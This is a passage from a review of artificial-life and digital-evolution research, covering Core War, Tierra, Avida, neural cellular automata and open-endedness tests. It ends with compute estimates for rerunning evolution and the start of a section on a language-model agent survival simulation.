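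Generality increased even when each new program had to face only the latest champion. That training rule alone can cycle through strategies without overall improvement, but the search in each round also started with all the earlier champions in its grid, so it did not have to rediscover their abilities. The increase also suggests that Core War has a substantial transitive component (if A beats B and B beats C, A tends to beat C), at least at the skill levels these programs reached.

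A longer history had a larger effect on cycles. The researchers counted every set of three programs in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when new programs faced the last ten champions instead of only the latest. The three-strategy game above shows why this helps. C can beat A, but it would lose 3 points overall against A, B and a copy of itself, so a search that scores strategies against all three would not return to C.

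*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach for much longer game-playing programs (500 to 1,700 lines). A language model rewrites the code, successful programs join the pool of opponents, and the opponents that are hardest to beat count for more.

### Similar behaviour, different code

The 96 runs had different starting points and different lists of opponents, yet their programs gradually came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues measured each program's behaviour by its fitness in one-on-one battles against each of the 317 human-written programs. The results varied less from run to run as the rounds went on. The researchers found this largely unexpected and compared it to birds and bats evolving wings separately.

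The code from different runs did not become more alike. Its embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists, continued to vary between runs by about the same amount. Embeddings do capture some of what matters about a program, since a simple statistical model could use them to predict about 44% of the variation in generality.

"Behaviour" here means results, and two programs can get similar results with different tactics. Some of the convergence may also come from improvement alone, because programs that win most of their battles have more similar results than programs that win about half. Programs with many parallel processes tended to do best, which is the clearest hint of a shared approach. An opponent has to stop all of a program's processes to win. Among programs with few processes, those that spread through more of the memory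 did better.

The convergence was also weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. The programs changed more slowly over time, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The results don't show that a single best Core War program exists or that the runs would ever reach it.

Some of the slowing is built into the method. Older champions never change, so each new champion changes the task less than the last one did. The second champion doubles the number of opponents, but the eleventh adds only a tenth. A program that does well against ten fixed opponents will probably still do well against eleven, so there is less selection pressure for its successors to differ from it. This explains why change slows within a run better than it explains why separate runs become similar.

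The separate runs also used the same language model, instructions, fitness formula and grid, any of which could have pushed them towards similar programs. *DEI* extends the method by using several language models, on the grounds that copies of a single model share its biases. The models exchange their best programs after each round.

As a further step, Kumar and colleagues suggest evolving many agents at the same time, as happens with species in nature. Older programs could then adapt to newer ones. Because the opponents would keep changing, a strategy that had become general by evolving against a fixed list of opponents might lose its advantage.

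## Which design choices decide whether one type takes over?

A small advantage is enough for a takeover if it lasts. If type A leaves 1% more offspring than type B in every generation, the ratio of A to B grows by 1% each time, and A goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. Both types persist if A's advantage is instead close to 1% when A is rare, shrinks steadily to zero as A reaches half of the population, and becomes a disadvantage beyond that. In that case, A spreads when it is rare but levels off at half, and if it starts at 90%, it declines to half.

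The second case is negative frequency dependence, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005) contrasts this with positive frequency dependence, in which a type does better as it becomes more common. Suppose two types are equally fit when the first makes up 20% of the population. If the frequency dependence is negative, the population returns to that point from either side. If it is positive, the first type takes over when it starts above 20% and dies out when it starts below. Tit for tat faced positive frequency dependence among constant defectors, since it could spread only once it exceeded one in 17 of the population.

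Many of the choices a designer makes matter because they change how a type's advantage depends on how common it is.

### One resource or several

In the simplest case, several species depend on the same single resource, and the one that uses it best drives out the others. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Chow points out that such a world may still contain two species at a given moment, while one is replacing the other.

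Ray tested whether one program would drive out another in Tierra by putting a 79-instruction program and a longer one into empty memory. He turned mutation off so that neither could evolve, and used settings that favoured short programs.

| Length of the other program | What happened |
|---|---|
| 80 or 81 | The two populations rose and fell in a stable cycle |
| 82 | A stable cycle for about 4 million executed instructions, then irregular swings that favoured neither |
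| 90 | Irregular swings that favoured the 79-instruction program |
| 93 | The longer program died out after about 6 million instructions |
| 89 | The longer program died out in less than 1 million instructions |

The 89-instruction program lost fastest because it needed about 40% more processor steps than normal to copy itself. Among the others, one program drove out another only when their lengths differed by more than ten instructions. Nearly equal competitors can therefore coexist for a long time even when they depend on exactly the same resources.

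More resources can allow lasting coexistence between types that are not nearly equal. In most Avida experiments, a program that performs a logical operation gets the same reward however many others perform it too. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) instead gave each of nine operations its own pool of resources, which refilled at a constant rate. The reward for an operation fell as programs drained its pool. The world was well mixed and always held 3,000 programs, all descended from one that could perform none of the operations. The researchers varied only the refill rate, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per time step, and ran each rate 25 times.

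The number of species was highest at intermediate inflow rates. It averaged about 3.5 when each pool gained 10 units per step and about three at 100 and 1,000 units. It stayed close to one at the lowest rate and fell substantially at the highest rates. No run ended with more than six species.

A single type dominated both when resources were scarce and when they were plentiful. When the resource pools refilled very slowly, the rewards were too small to make the operations worthwhile, so the successful programs lived on the basic energy that every program receives. When the pools refilled very fast, they never ran low, so the rewards for the easiest operations stayed high however many programs performed them. The type that could grow fastest on those rewards then dominated. A popular resource became scarce enough to give programs that used something else an advantage only when the pools refilled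 at intermediate rates.

To check that this was what let the species coexist, the researchers took a community of six species, turned off mutation, and made each species rare in turn. Every species recovered, and the community returned to the same proportions each time. This is strong evidence, because a species that was slowly dying out would not have recovered.

Nine resources never supported nine species. Chow found that most species used several resources and shared the popular ones, which left fewer unused for newcomers. Some operations also took more effort than they were worth. Doubling the length of the runs did not raise the average number of species above 3.5, although species still appeared and disappeared, and a new one occasionally displaced two others at once.

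The species counts depend partly on how a species is defined. These programs do not mate, so a species is a cluster of programs closely related by descent. Chow set the cut-off for relatedness so that 75% of runs with unlimited resources would count as having one species. This helps to explain the low counts where resources were nearly unlimited, but not the recovery of rare species at intermediate resource levels.

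### Parasites

A parasite can have a similar effect to a depleted resource if it does the most harm to whichever host is most common. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, again without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 of the 20 host types survived along with the parasite.

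Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, a species whose presence keeps many others in an ecosystem. He described only one run with the parasite and one without, and did not trace how it protected the longer hosts. A Tierran parasite needs a suitable host nearby, so parasites may have multiplied around the most common hosts and crowded them out.

The mechanism is clearer in Avida, where parasites can infect only hosts that share a logical operation with them. The more common a set of operations becomes among hosts, the more hosts a matching parasite can infect. Fortuna and colleagues add that resistance slows copying, because more operations, or more complicated ones, need more code, and longer programs take longer to copy. This gives susceptible hosts an advantage wherever parasites are rare.

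Worlds with parasites can contain many types. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions* analyses 100 networks of Avida hosts and parasites that evolved under a wide range of conditions. Each had about 20 types of host and 20 of parasite on average. But the number of host types ranged from one to 65, so parasites do not guarantee variety. Because every world had parasites, the averages also don't show how many types of host would have survived without them.

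Exploitation can also make a population more uniform. In Tierra's arms race, the hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites and filled the simulation's memory with their close relatives.

Mutual dependence prevents takeover more reliably. Ray cut the ancestor program into two overlapping pieces, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce only together. They formed a stable partnership, and neither could take over because it needed the other to reproduce. Ray built this pair by hand and did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved in Tierra.

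### Neighbours or the whole population

In Avida, the experimenter chooses whether a newborn program goes next to its parent or anywhere in the world. This strongly affects how fast a type can spread. In a well-mixed world of a million cells, a type that doubles every generation could fill the world in 20 generations. If every offspring must go into one of the eight cells around its parent, the type's territory can grow by only one cell in each direction per generation, so it takes at least 500 generations to spread from the centre of the world to the edges.

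Delaying a takeover gives other types time to adapt, but it does not make coexistence permanent. Barricelli's parallel rows of numbers evolved for thousands of generations, and one type still occupied all of them by the end. Local contact may not preserve variety in the meantime either. In the machine-code world of Jha and colleagues, programs that met only their neighbours were more alike than programs paired at random.

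Space has a more lasting effect when conditions differ from place to place. Chow describes experiments in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, grown in an unshaken vessel of broth, evolved into three forms that lived at the surface, in the liquid and at the bottom. It diversified much less when the experimenters shook the vessel, which mixed the bacteria and evened out the conditions. Such differences are not essential for coexistence, since the species in the Avida experiment with nine resources coexisted in a world with no spatial structure.

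### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, the fastest replicator can lose to a slower one that mutations rarely break. Suppose a fast program makes three copies in the time a slow one makes two, but a mutation ruins the fast program nine times in ten and the slow one three times in ten. If 10% of copies contain a mutation, the fast program averages 2.73 working copies and the slow one 1.94. If 90% do, the averages are 0.57 and 1.46. The slow program leaves more working copies when more than about 48% of copies contain a mutation.

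Biologists call this survival of the flattest. On a landscape where height represents fitness, the fast program sits on a sharp peak and the slow one on a broad plateau, where a small step in any direction barely changes fitness. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, the first demonstrations used Avida, and researchers then extended them to viruses that infect bacteria. The effect determines which type takes over, but a takeover can happen at any mutation rate.

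The mutation rate can also affect how many types coexist and how quickly they improve. Ray ran Tierra at eight different rates. When a mutation hit every program or every second program in each generation, the whole community often died out. Programs became efficient fastest when one in four had a mutation. Program lengths varied most, and stayed varied longest, when one in eight or one in 16 had a mutation.

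### Who gets to run, and who dies

Tierra's slicer shows how a line in the operating system can decide what kind of program wins. The experimenter can make each program's share of processor time proportional to its length raised to some power. If the work of copying is proportional to length, a program's rate of reproduction is then proportional to

length^(power − 1)

With a power of 0, a program of 40 instructions reproduces twice as fast as one of 80. With a power of 1, they reproduce at the same rate, and with a power of 2, the longer program reproduces twice as fast. When Ray favoured long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, but in one run they exceeded 23,000.

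In Ray's long runs with neutral settings, whether one type seemed to have taken over depended on when the run was observed. After the programs had grown to between 400 and 800 instructions, one or two lengths dominated for long periods. Each time, the dominance eventually gave way to a period in which no length led, and at the most chaotic moments no program produced offspring of its own length.

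The effects of death rules are harder to assess. Under random replacement, the rule in the Avida study *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, a type may spread through luck. The Avida programs in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* also die if they execute 2,000 instructions without finishing a copy. This limit removes slow replicators even if they use a resource that no other type uses, which should make coexistence harder. That prediction is only inferred from the rules, and a direct test would need to vary the limit and count the surviving types.

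### What a larger world changes

A larger population can speed up or slow down takeover. A mutant starts as a single individual, and in standard models a 1% fitness advantage gives it about a 2% chance of surviving the first generations and spreading. A larger population produces more mutants, so a successful one arises sooner. But if two types are equally fit, one eventually disappears by chance, which takes longer in a larger population.

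Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues ran the largest recent test in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). Their agents live on a grid and need water, energy and a material called biomass. Each has a small neural network, which it inherits from one parent with random changes. The agents have no goal or reward and do not learn during their lives. The grids ranged from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, and the largest held more than 60,000 agents.

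In one landscape, a beach, agents that wandered inland usually died of thirst and left their biomass there. The total amount of biomass was fixed, so the water gradually emptied of it and the population shrank. The population could recover if agents evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water. The researchers called this mining, and counted it as having happened when the biomass on dry land fell at least 10% below its peak. These are the results for agents with a built-in compass:

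| Width of the world in cells | Runs with mining | Runs in which everyone died |
|---|---|---|
| 256, 512 or 1,024 | 4 of 4 at each size | 0 of 4 at each size |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Without a compass, mining evolved in only one of 20 runs, and every population died out except those in the largest world.

Another 192 runs compared two of the world sizes, 128 and 512 cells wide. Extinction was about 25 times as frequent per unit of time in the smaller worlds. Mining evolved at about six times the rate in the larger worlds.

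Splitting the same total space into separate, smaller worlds changed the outcome. Bejjani and colleagues compared four worlds 512 cells wide with 64 worlds 128 cells wide, keeping the total area and the total number of starting agents the same. Mining evolved in all four large worlds and none of their populations died out, while many populations in the small worlds did.

The number of agents at the start made almost no difference. In worlds 256 cells wide, populations that began with 128 to 8,192 agents reached similar sizes within the first 50,000 of 2 million steps, because the same amount of food limited them all. When the researchers put biomass in half of the cells instead of one in 16, the average peak population rose from about 1,600 to about 5,400, mining became more reliable, and extinction became rarer.

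These experiments measured extinction, feeding, mining and killing, but not how many lineages survived. A population can escape extinction even if one lineage replaces all the others. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that large worlds preserve variety because a successful mutant takes longer to spread across them. That explanation is consistent with mutants spreading through local contact, but their measurements do not test it directly.

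### Removing the loser or giving it a share

Darwin and Core War rewarded programs for eliminating their rivals. Bejjani and colleagues varied how deadly attacks were in a simulated ocean world, where agents could eat the biomass of those they killed. At full strength, one attack killed any agent in its range. When the researchers halved the damage, fewer attacks killed anyone, so attacking was less rewarding and selection favoured it less. Agents attacked less often, and the population grew.

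Contests can also end with the competitors sharing what they fought over. Zhang, Risi and Darlow (2025), in *Petri Dish NCA*, built a world in which several neural networks compete for territory on a grid. Each network is a neural cellular automaton, which means that it looks at a small neighbourhood and proposes a change to the cell in the middle. Its proposal includes an attack and a defence, both lists of numbers, and its strength in a cell depends on how closely its attack lines up with its rivals' defences. A formula called softmax then converts the strengths sᵢ into shares of the cell:

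shareᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, sets how much of a cell the stronger network gets. If two networks have strengths of 2 and 1, the stronger gets 58% of the cell when τ is 3, 73% when τ is 1, and more than 99.99% when τ is 0.1. A network whose share falls below a threshold, 40% in the original version, loses the cell.

*Digital Ecosystems* (Darlow, 2026) turned this world into a program that anyone can run and adjust in a web browser. In one experiment with five networks, Darlow set τ to 0.1, so that the winner took nearly everything in each cell, but no network took over the grid. The networks were almost equally strong, and tiny fluctuations kept changing the winner of each cell. A low survival threshold produced a fine, flickering mixture, while a threshold of 0.8 let the networks settle into small territories that lasted for thousands of steps.

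But other rules in Digital Ecosystems help the weakest networks survive. Networks with little territory get a bonus in contests, and when one has almost vanished, the program plants five new cells for it at random places. Darlow acknowledges that the coexistence is therefore "not emergent stability", and that turning off the replanting would show whether the networks could coexist without help.

### When the competitors learn

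The networks in these two worlds adapt by gradient descent rather than by reproducing. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. In Petri Dish NCA, each network's score is the logarithm of its total territory, and the adjustments continue throughout the simulation. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 15 networks on grids of 256 × 256 cells. They saw spiral waves. They also saw pairs of networks whose territories grew and shrank together, and took this as a sign of cooperation. Their evidence is a selection of individual runs, and two networks can also grow together because the same rival is retreating from both.

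Learning can make a takeover more likely. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Petri Dish NCA often freezes, dissolves into noise or ends up with one network in control unless somebody tunes its settings carefully. The paper attributes this to gradient descent, which tends to reinforce a pattern of interaction once it dominates.

Sakana AI, the company behind both worlds, describes the opposite effect in its announcement of the newer browser version, *Digital Ecosystems*. According to the announcement, learning holds the system together by pushing back species that have spread too far and helping stagnant ones to grow. The two accounts are compatible because the networks learn different things. In Petri Dish NCA, each network learns to enlarge its own territory. In the browser version, learning stabilises the population because Darlow trains all the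 networks on a shared score that rewards stability, giving most weight to the weakest network and adding a bonus for equal territories.

The method of learning can matter as well. Darlow saved one state of the world and continued it with three versions of gradient descent, each at a low and a high learning rate:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | All five networks settled at about 2,500 to 5,000 cells each |
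| With momentum, which carries earlier adjustments forward | The networks took turns in the lead; at the high rate, one was locked out permanently |
| Adam, which rescales each adjustment according to recent ones | Large waves at the low rate; at the high rate, single networks briefly held about 75% of the grid |

Darlow presents these results as exploratory. The simulation is not exactly repeatable. Two reruns from one saved state differed in who owned 26% of the cells after only 94 steps, though mostly along contested borders. The lockout in particular could be a chance result of one run.

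Berdica and colleagues countered takeovers in another way, by selecting among whole worlds. They ran 30 copies of Petri Dish NCA with seven networks in each, and scored every world by how much it differed from earlier worlds and other current ones. Altered copies of the most unusual worlds then replaced the least unusual. Like MAP-Elites in the Core War experiments, this method preserves variety. The worlds kept producing new patterns, such as clusters of cells that broke away and colonised distant areas. A world that one network had filled scored badly if other worlds had already ended that way, so the pressure for variety came from the researchers' score and not from competition between the networks.

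Several of these choices work in opposite directions under different conditions:

| Design choice | Effect on takeover | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Several that run low favour coexistence; very scarce or unlimited ones favour a single type | Chow and colleagues: 25 runs at each rate, and recovery of rare species | Strong within Avida |
| Contact | Local contact slows takeover; lasting coexistence is more likely if conditions vary from place to place | Bacteria in shaken and unshaken vessels; mixed results in digital worlds | Moderate |
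| Parasites | Can preserve more types of host; exploiters that eliminate parasites can leave a uniform population | Ray: one run with the parasite and one without | Suggestive |
| Mutation rate | High rates favour robust types over fast ones; moderately high rates gave the most variety in Tierra | Avida and virus experiments; Ray's eight rates | Strong for which type wins, weaker for coexistence |
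| Processor time | Decides whether short or long programs spread | Ray's runs with different settings | Strong within Tierra |
| Death | Random replacement increases the role of chance; a time limit removes slow types | Mostly reasoning from the rules | Weak |
| Contests | Deadlier attacks make killing more worthwhile; winner-take-all cells need not produce one overall winner | Bejjani and colleagues; Darlow | Weak for takeover |
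| World size | Larger worlds make extinction rarer; the effect on the number of lineages is unknown | Bejjani and colleagues: 192 runs comparing two sizes | Strong for extinction, indirect for takeover |
| Learning | Can reinforce a leader or restrain it, depending on what the score rewards | Berdica and colleagues; Darlow | Exploratory |

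## Do these worlds keep producing new abilities, or do they stall?

Most of these worlds stall, as Tierra did. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity. If evolution stops at efficient copying and simple parasites, it will not produce valuable inventions, nor will it produce a cunning adversary unless the experimenter starts with agents that are already capable.

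A population that seems to have stalled can start changing again. In Ray's long runs, Tierran programs suddenly grew several times longer after a long period of little change. Constant change is not necessarily progress either, since a population can keep cycling through the same strategies. Researchers therefore wanted a way to count only the novelty that proves useful.

### Counting the genes that last

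The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed such a measure, evolutionary activity, in the early 1990s. It assumes that whatever persists in an evolving population is probably useful. The researcher first decides what to count, such as genes, whole programs or species. Each of these components has an activity aᵢ, the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, or zero if it is absent now. The total activity of the world is

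A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

Genes can also persist by luck, so the experimenter runs a "shadow" population alongside the real one as a control. Each birth or death in the real population triggers one in the shadow population, but there chance decides which agent reproduces or dies. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, describes a refined version that resets the shadow population to match the real one after every snapshot. A gene gains a point if only the real population still has it at the next snapshot, and loses a point if only the shadow population does.

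Suppose that a world contains three genes after 1,000 snapshots:

| Gene | Snapshots with the gene in the real population | Snapshots with the gene in the shadow population | Adaptive activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| B | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 110 | −60 |

Gene C's score of −60 shows how far chance and harmful effects can move a score, so a gene counts as significant only if its score exceeds 60. Gene A crosses this threshold, but gene B doesn't. A world passes the full test if its total and median adaptive activity keep rising and new genes keep crossing the threshold.

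The simpler count, without a shadow population, can keep rising in a world where evolution has stopped. If the same 50 genes persisted forever, total activity would grow by 50 at every step. The full test is less likely to give a false pass. Channon reports that in 2005 Stout and Spector tried to make systems that nobody would call lifelike pass it, including some that changed only by genetic drift and some with fixed or regularly changing goals, but none did.

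*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls the activity test the best method available, but notes that few researchers use it and that it does not show whether new activity builds on earlier advances. The test also requires researchers to decide in advance what to count, although an open-ended world should produce things nobody expected. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes this problem as common to most definitions of open-endedness.

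### What kind of novelty counts?

The activity test covers only one kind of open-endedness. Packard and colleagues distinguish four, known as the Tokyo categories after the workshop where they took shape:

- **New entities and interactions:** interesting new kinds of either keep appearing.
- **Evolvability:** the population's capacity to evolve itself keeps evolving.
- **Major transitions:** agents that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger whole, as cells did in animals.
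- **Semantic evolution:** meanings change, as when users of a web service combine old tags in new ways.

Channon's procedure tests for the first category, which he considers a foundation for evolvability and major transitions. He counts a new kind of agent as "interesting" if it carries a new gene that has crossed the significance threshold.

In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of open-endedness that needs no list of genes. A system is open-ended for an observer trying to predict what it will produce next if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if later products become harder and harder to predict once the observer stops learning. They are learnable if seeing more of the system's history makes them easier to predict.

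Random noise fails this test because studying old noise does not help to predict new noise. A world that only reshuffles familiar parts also fails, because it stops surprising an observer who has learned the pattern. But the result can depend on the observer's memory and ability to learn, so two observers may disagree about the same world.

### Geb, the world that passed

*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau applied his activity test to several digital worlds, including Tierra, and found unbounded evolution in none of them. The fossil record passes the same test. Bedau and his colleagues did not use a shadow population for fossils, because they reasoned that badly adapted families would usually die out before leaving fossils.

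Geb, which Channon built himself, is the only artificial world to pass the full test while being self-contained, meaning that no people or natural processes keep feeding new material into it. Geb's agents move around a grid, and each has a neural network that grows from inherited rules. A rule can replace one neuron with up to two new ones and specify their connections. The networks control actions such as turning, killing and reproducing, and nobody scores the agents. Channon counted as genes only the rules that agents used to grow their networks, and he left out the parts of those rules that often changed without any effect.

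*Passing the ALife test* (2001) describes 20 runs. The run it reports in detail lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births, although the population never exceeded 400. Total activity kept rising and useful new genes kept appearing. Sixteen other runs were similar, but three failed. In two of them, the population effectively died out. In the third, a mutation spread that made agents turn on the spot and try to kill without reproducing.

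Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow population drifted away from the real one, which made the comparison unfair. A single gene that never disappears can also make average activity rise forever, so he recommended using the median. By that measure, Geb's advantage over its shadow population appeared to level off. Channon later introduced the resetting method to fix the comparison, and Geb passed the stricter test.

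Geb's agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. Channon can't say what else they evolved to do, because their later behaviour is too hard to interpret. The test shows that useful new genes kept spreading, but nobody has shown a long series of recognisable new abilities. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, say that researchers also dispute whether a gene's persistence proves that it is useful.

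In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon next tested whether a larger world would produce more complex agents. He varied the width of the world from 10 to 80 cells and the maximum network size from 20 to 160 neurons, with 20 runs for each combination. The most complex agents had more active genes when both limits rose together, but complexity levelled off when only one rose.

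The growth was very slow. Each time both limits doubled, the most complex agents gained about 1.9 active genes. They had about 16 at the largest settings, and by Channon's formula they would have about 53 if both limits were a million times higher. At Geb's rate, reaching the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes of the worm *C. elegans* would take more than 10,000 further doublings. Genes in Geb and in worms are not equivalent, but no plausible way of converting between them would make such growth practical.

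### A partial pass in 2026

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's procedure to Sinapayen's Tree of Life Simulation. Random agents keep appearing in the middle of a 50 × 50 grid. Most die childless, but within a few hundred time steps some usually start an unbroken line of descendants. Agents live by eating others in the same cell. An agent can attack only prey that its inherited sensors detect. A speed sensor set to 10, for example, detects prey with speeds from 5 to 15. The attacker gains all the prey's energy if it has more energy than the prey, and both lose energy if it does not.

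The researchers ran the simulation 20 times, for two million steps each, and judged the resulting curves by eye:

| Test | Result in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Total activity, without a shadow population | Kept rising in 8, levelled off in 4, unclear in 8 |
| Total and median adaptive activity | Levelled off or fell in all 20 |
| New adaptive activity | Close to zero most of the time in all 20 |

The partial pass is weak evidence of open-endedness, because total activity can rise just because old genes persist. The failure is also inconclusive. De Pinho and Sinapayen counted each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene, and they suggest that counting individuals or species might give a different result. Their list of traits also left out the sensors, which determine what an agent can eat. If predators kept evolving new ways to detect prey, the test would have detected this only through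 its effects on other traits.

### Chromaria and four proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley approached the problem from the other direction. They proposed four conditions that any open-ended world must meet, on Earth or in a computer:

1. Agents must meet some demanding minimum standard before they can reproduce.
2. New agents must create new ways of meeting that standard, as the evolution of trees made giraffes possible.
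3. Agents must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of agents must have no built-in limit.

They designed a world called Chromaria to meet all four. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre and search for a place to plant themselves. Each gets one attempt, which succeeds only if the colours it senses there suitably match its own. Only creatures that succeed can reproduce. At first, they can plant only at the world's colourful borders. But successful creatures stay where they planted and become part of the environment, so a creature with a new colour gives later ones a new place to plant.

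Chromaria stagnated when Soros and Stanley removed one of the four conditions. This supports the idea that the removed condition matters, at least in Chromaria, but they left open whether the four together are enough. They judged open-endedness by whether new behaviours kept appearing, so Chromaria's results are not directly comparable with Geb's.

### Why do worlds stall?

Researchers agree more about the signs of open-ended evolution than about its causes. At least four explanations for stalling are plausible, and each predicts that a different change would restart progress:

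| Suspected cause | Change that should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | Add more ways to make a living, or let agents create them | Chromaria stagnated without one of its conditions |
| Too little computation | Run larger populations for longer and change nothing else | Geb's agents grew more complex, but only logarithmically |
| Closed system | Keep supplying new challenges from outside | Technology and web services keep evolving, but people drive them |
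| Poor genetic language | Keep the world the same and change how genes describe agents | Early results from a platform called Genesis |

In its strict form, the "closed system" explanation is that a closed, deterministic computer world with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, because it has a finite number of states. *PEPA* (2026), a study of autonomous robots, describes a definition by Adams and colleagues that builds on this fact. Under this definition, evolution is unbounded if the organisms' states, or the rules that govern them, go longer without repeating than an equivalent isolated system could.

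Repetition cannot explain why real simulations stall, however. Tierra's memory held about 60,000 five-bit instructions, so it had at least 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and no run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. If being closed matters in practice, it is probably because nothing new arrives for the agents to adapt to. In that case, enriching the environment once would improve the agents' abilities only until they levelled off again, while a steady supply of new challenges would keep them improving.

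*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) argues that a shortage of computing power is at least part of the problem. Geb's results support this, but they also show the risk of testing one explanation at a time. Raising only the population limit or only the neuron limit soon stopped helping, so an experimenter who tried just one could have wrongly concluded that it did not matter.

According to *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), evolution under constraints alone stalled in the Genesis experiments, and letting agents alter their surroundings by secreting chemicals did not prevent this. The next version gave agents a richer genetic encoding, in which genes describe a network that generates the agent's structure. It also grouped similar agents into species to protect new structures while they improved. Genome size and the number of species then differed from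 those in control runs. But *Genesis* (2026), a companion paper, says that these early runs used only two random seeds and lasted 500 generations, too little to establish the effect. The encoding and the protection were also introduced together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Planting a more capable agent in a stalled world would be an easier way to narrow down why it stalled. If the agent thrives, the environment already rewards greater ability, and evolution failed to find it because the genetic language hindered it or the search was too short. If the agent dies out, the environment probably does not reward that ability. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues similarly planted replicators in their SUBLEQ soups, where none had arisen unaided. The replicators often took over, so the obstacle was finding a replicator, not keeping it alive.

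### What would it cost to rerun evolution?

The history of life would suggest how much computing power is enough if computing power were the only obstacle. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. It assumes 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, and multiplies by ten to allow for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. The simulation must also run a billion times faster than life. If simulating each neuron for one second takes 1,000 operations, the computer must perform 10³⁷ operations per second. More realistic neuron models raise this to about 10⁴⁰.

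The estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The lower end looks too low, since even the crudest neuron models mentioned would reduce the estimate only to about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶.

An engineer rerunning evolution could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection did not do. Shulman and Bostrom said the reduction might be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but that they had no good basis for choosing among these figures. They also warned that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that a rerun would succeed. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to ask how likely it was would live on a planet where it had evolved.

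In an influential 2020 report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar method to estimate that animal nervous systems had performed 10⁴¹ operations in total. Shulman and Bostrom's speeds, kept up for a year, come to between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's estimate leaves out the environment the animals lived in, and so could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

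Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the replies and added two estimates of their own:

| Basis of the estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of neural activity | 10⁴¹ |
| Simulating the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |
| All the solar energy Earth received, used at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
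| The same energy, used as efficiently as a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same energy, used as efficiently as a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

Ahuja and Schmidt favoured the last figure as an upper bound, but they called their work a draft and questioned whether operations can be converted into intelligence at all. The environment makes the largest difference. By their estimates, a simple one would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ operations, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹, while a molecular simulation would need far more operations than everything else. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward intelligence would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nobody has yet shown that an environment that is feasible to simulate is also rich enough to keep evolution from stalling.

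## What do language-model agents do when they must compete to survive?

Simulations can avoid the slow search for capable agents by starting with large language models, which can already plan, negotiate and write code. In Digital Red Queen, a language model wrote programs for Core War, but in most of the experiments below, language models choose the agents' actions directly.

Only some of these experiments involve selection, which can act if agents have offspring that inherit their traits, or if successful strategies or advice pass to a new generation. In other experiments, the same agents interact until the run ends. None of the experiments changes a language model's weights, the numbers set during training.

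### How TerraLingua works

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin published *TerraLingua* in March 2026. Its simulated world is a grid of 50 × 50 cells whose opposite edges join. Each run starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy. Agents lose one unit per time step and regain energy by eating food. They die when they run out of energy or reach 100 steps of age.

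All the agents run on the same open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. At every step, the model receives a description of the agent's surroundings, energy, remaining lifetime and personality, along with messages from neighbours and a short note the agent wrote to itself at the previous step. The model then picks one action. An agent can move, reproduce, give energy to a neighbour or take energy from one.

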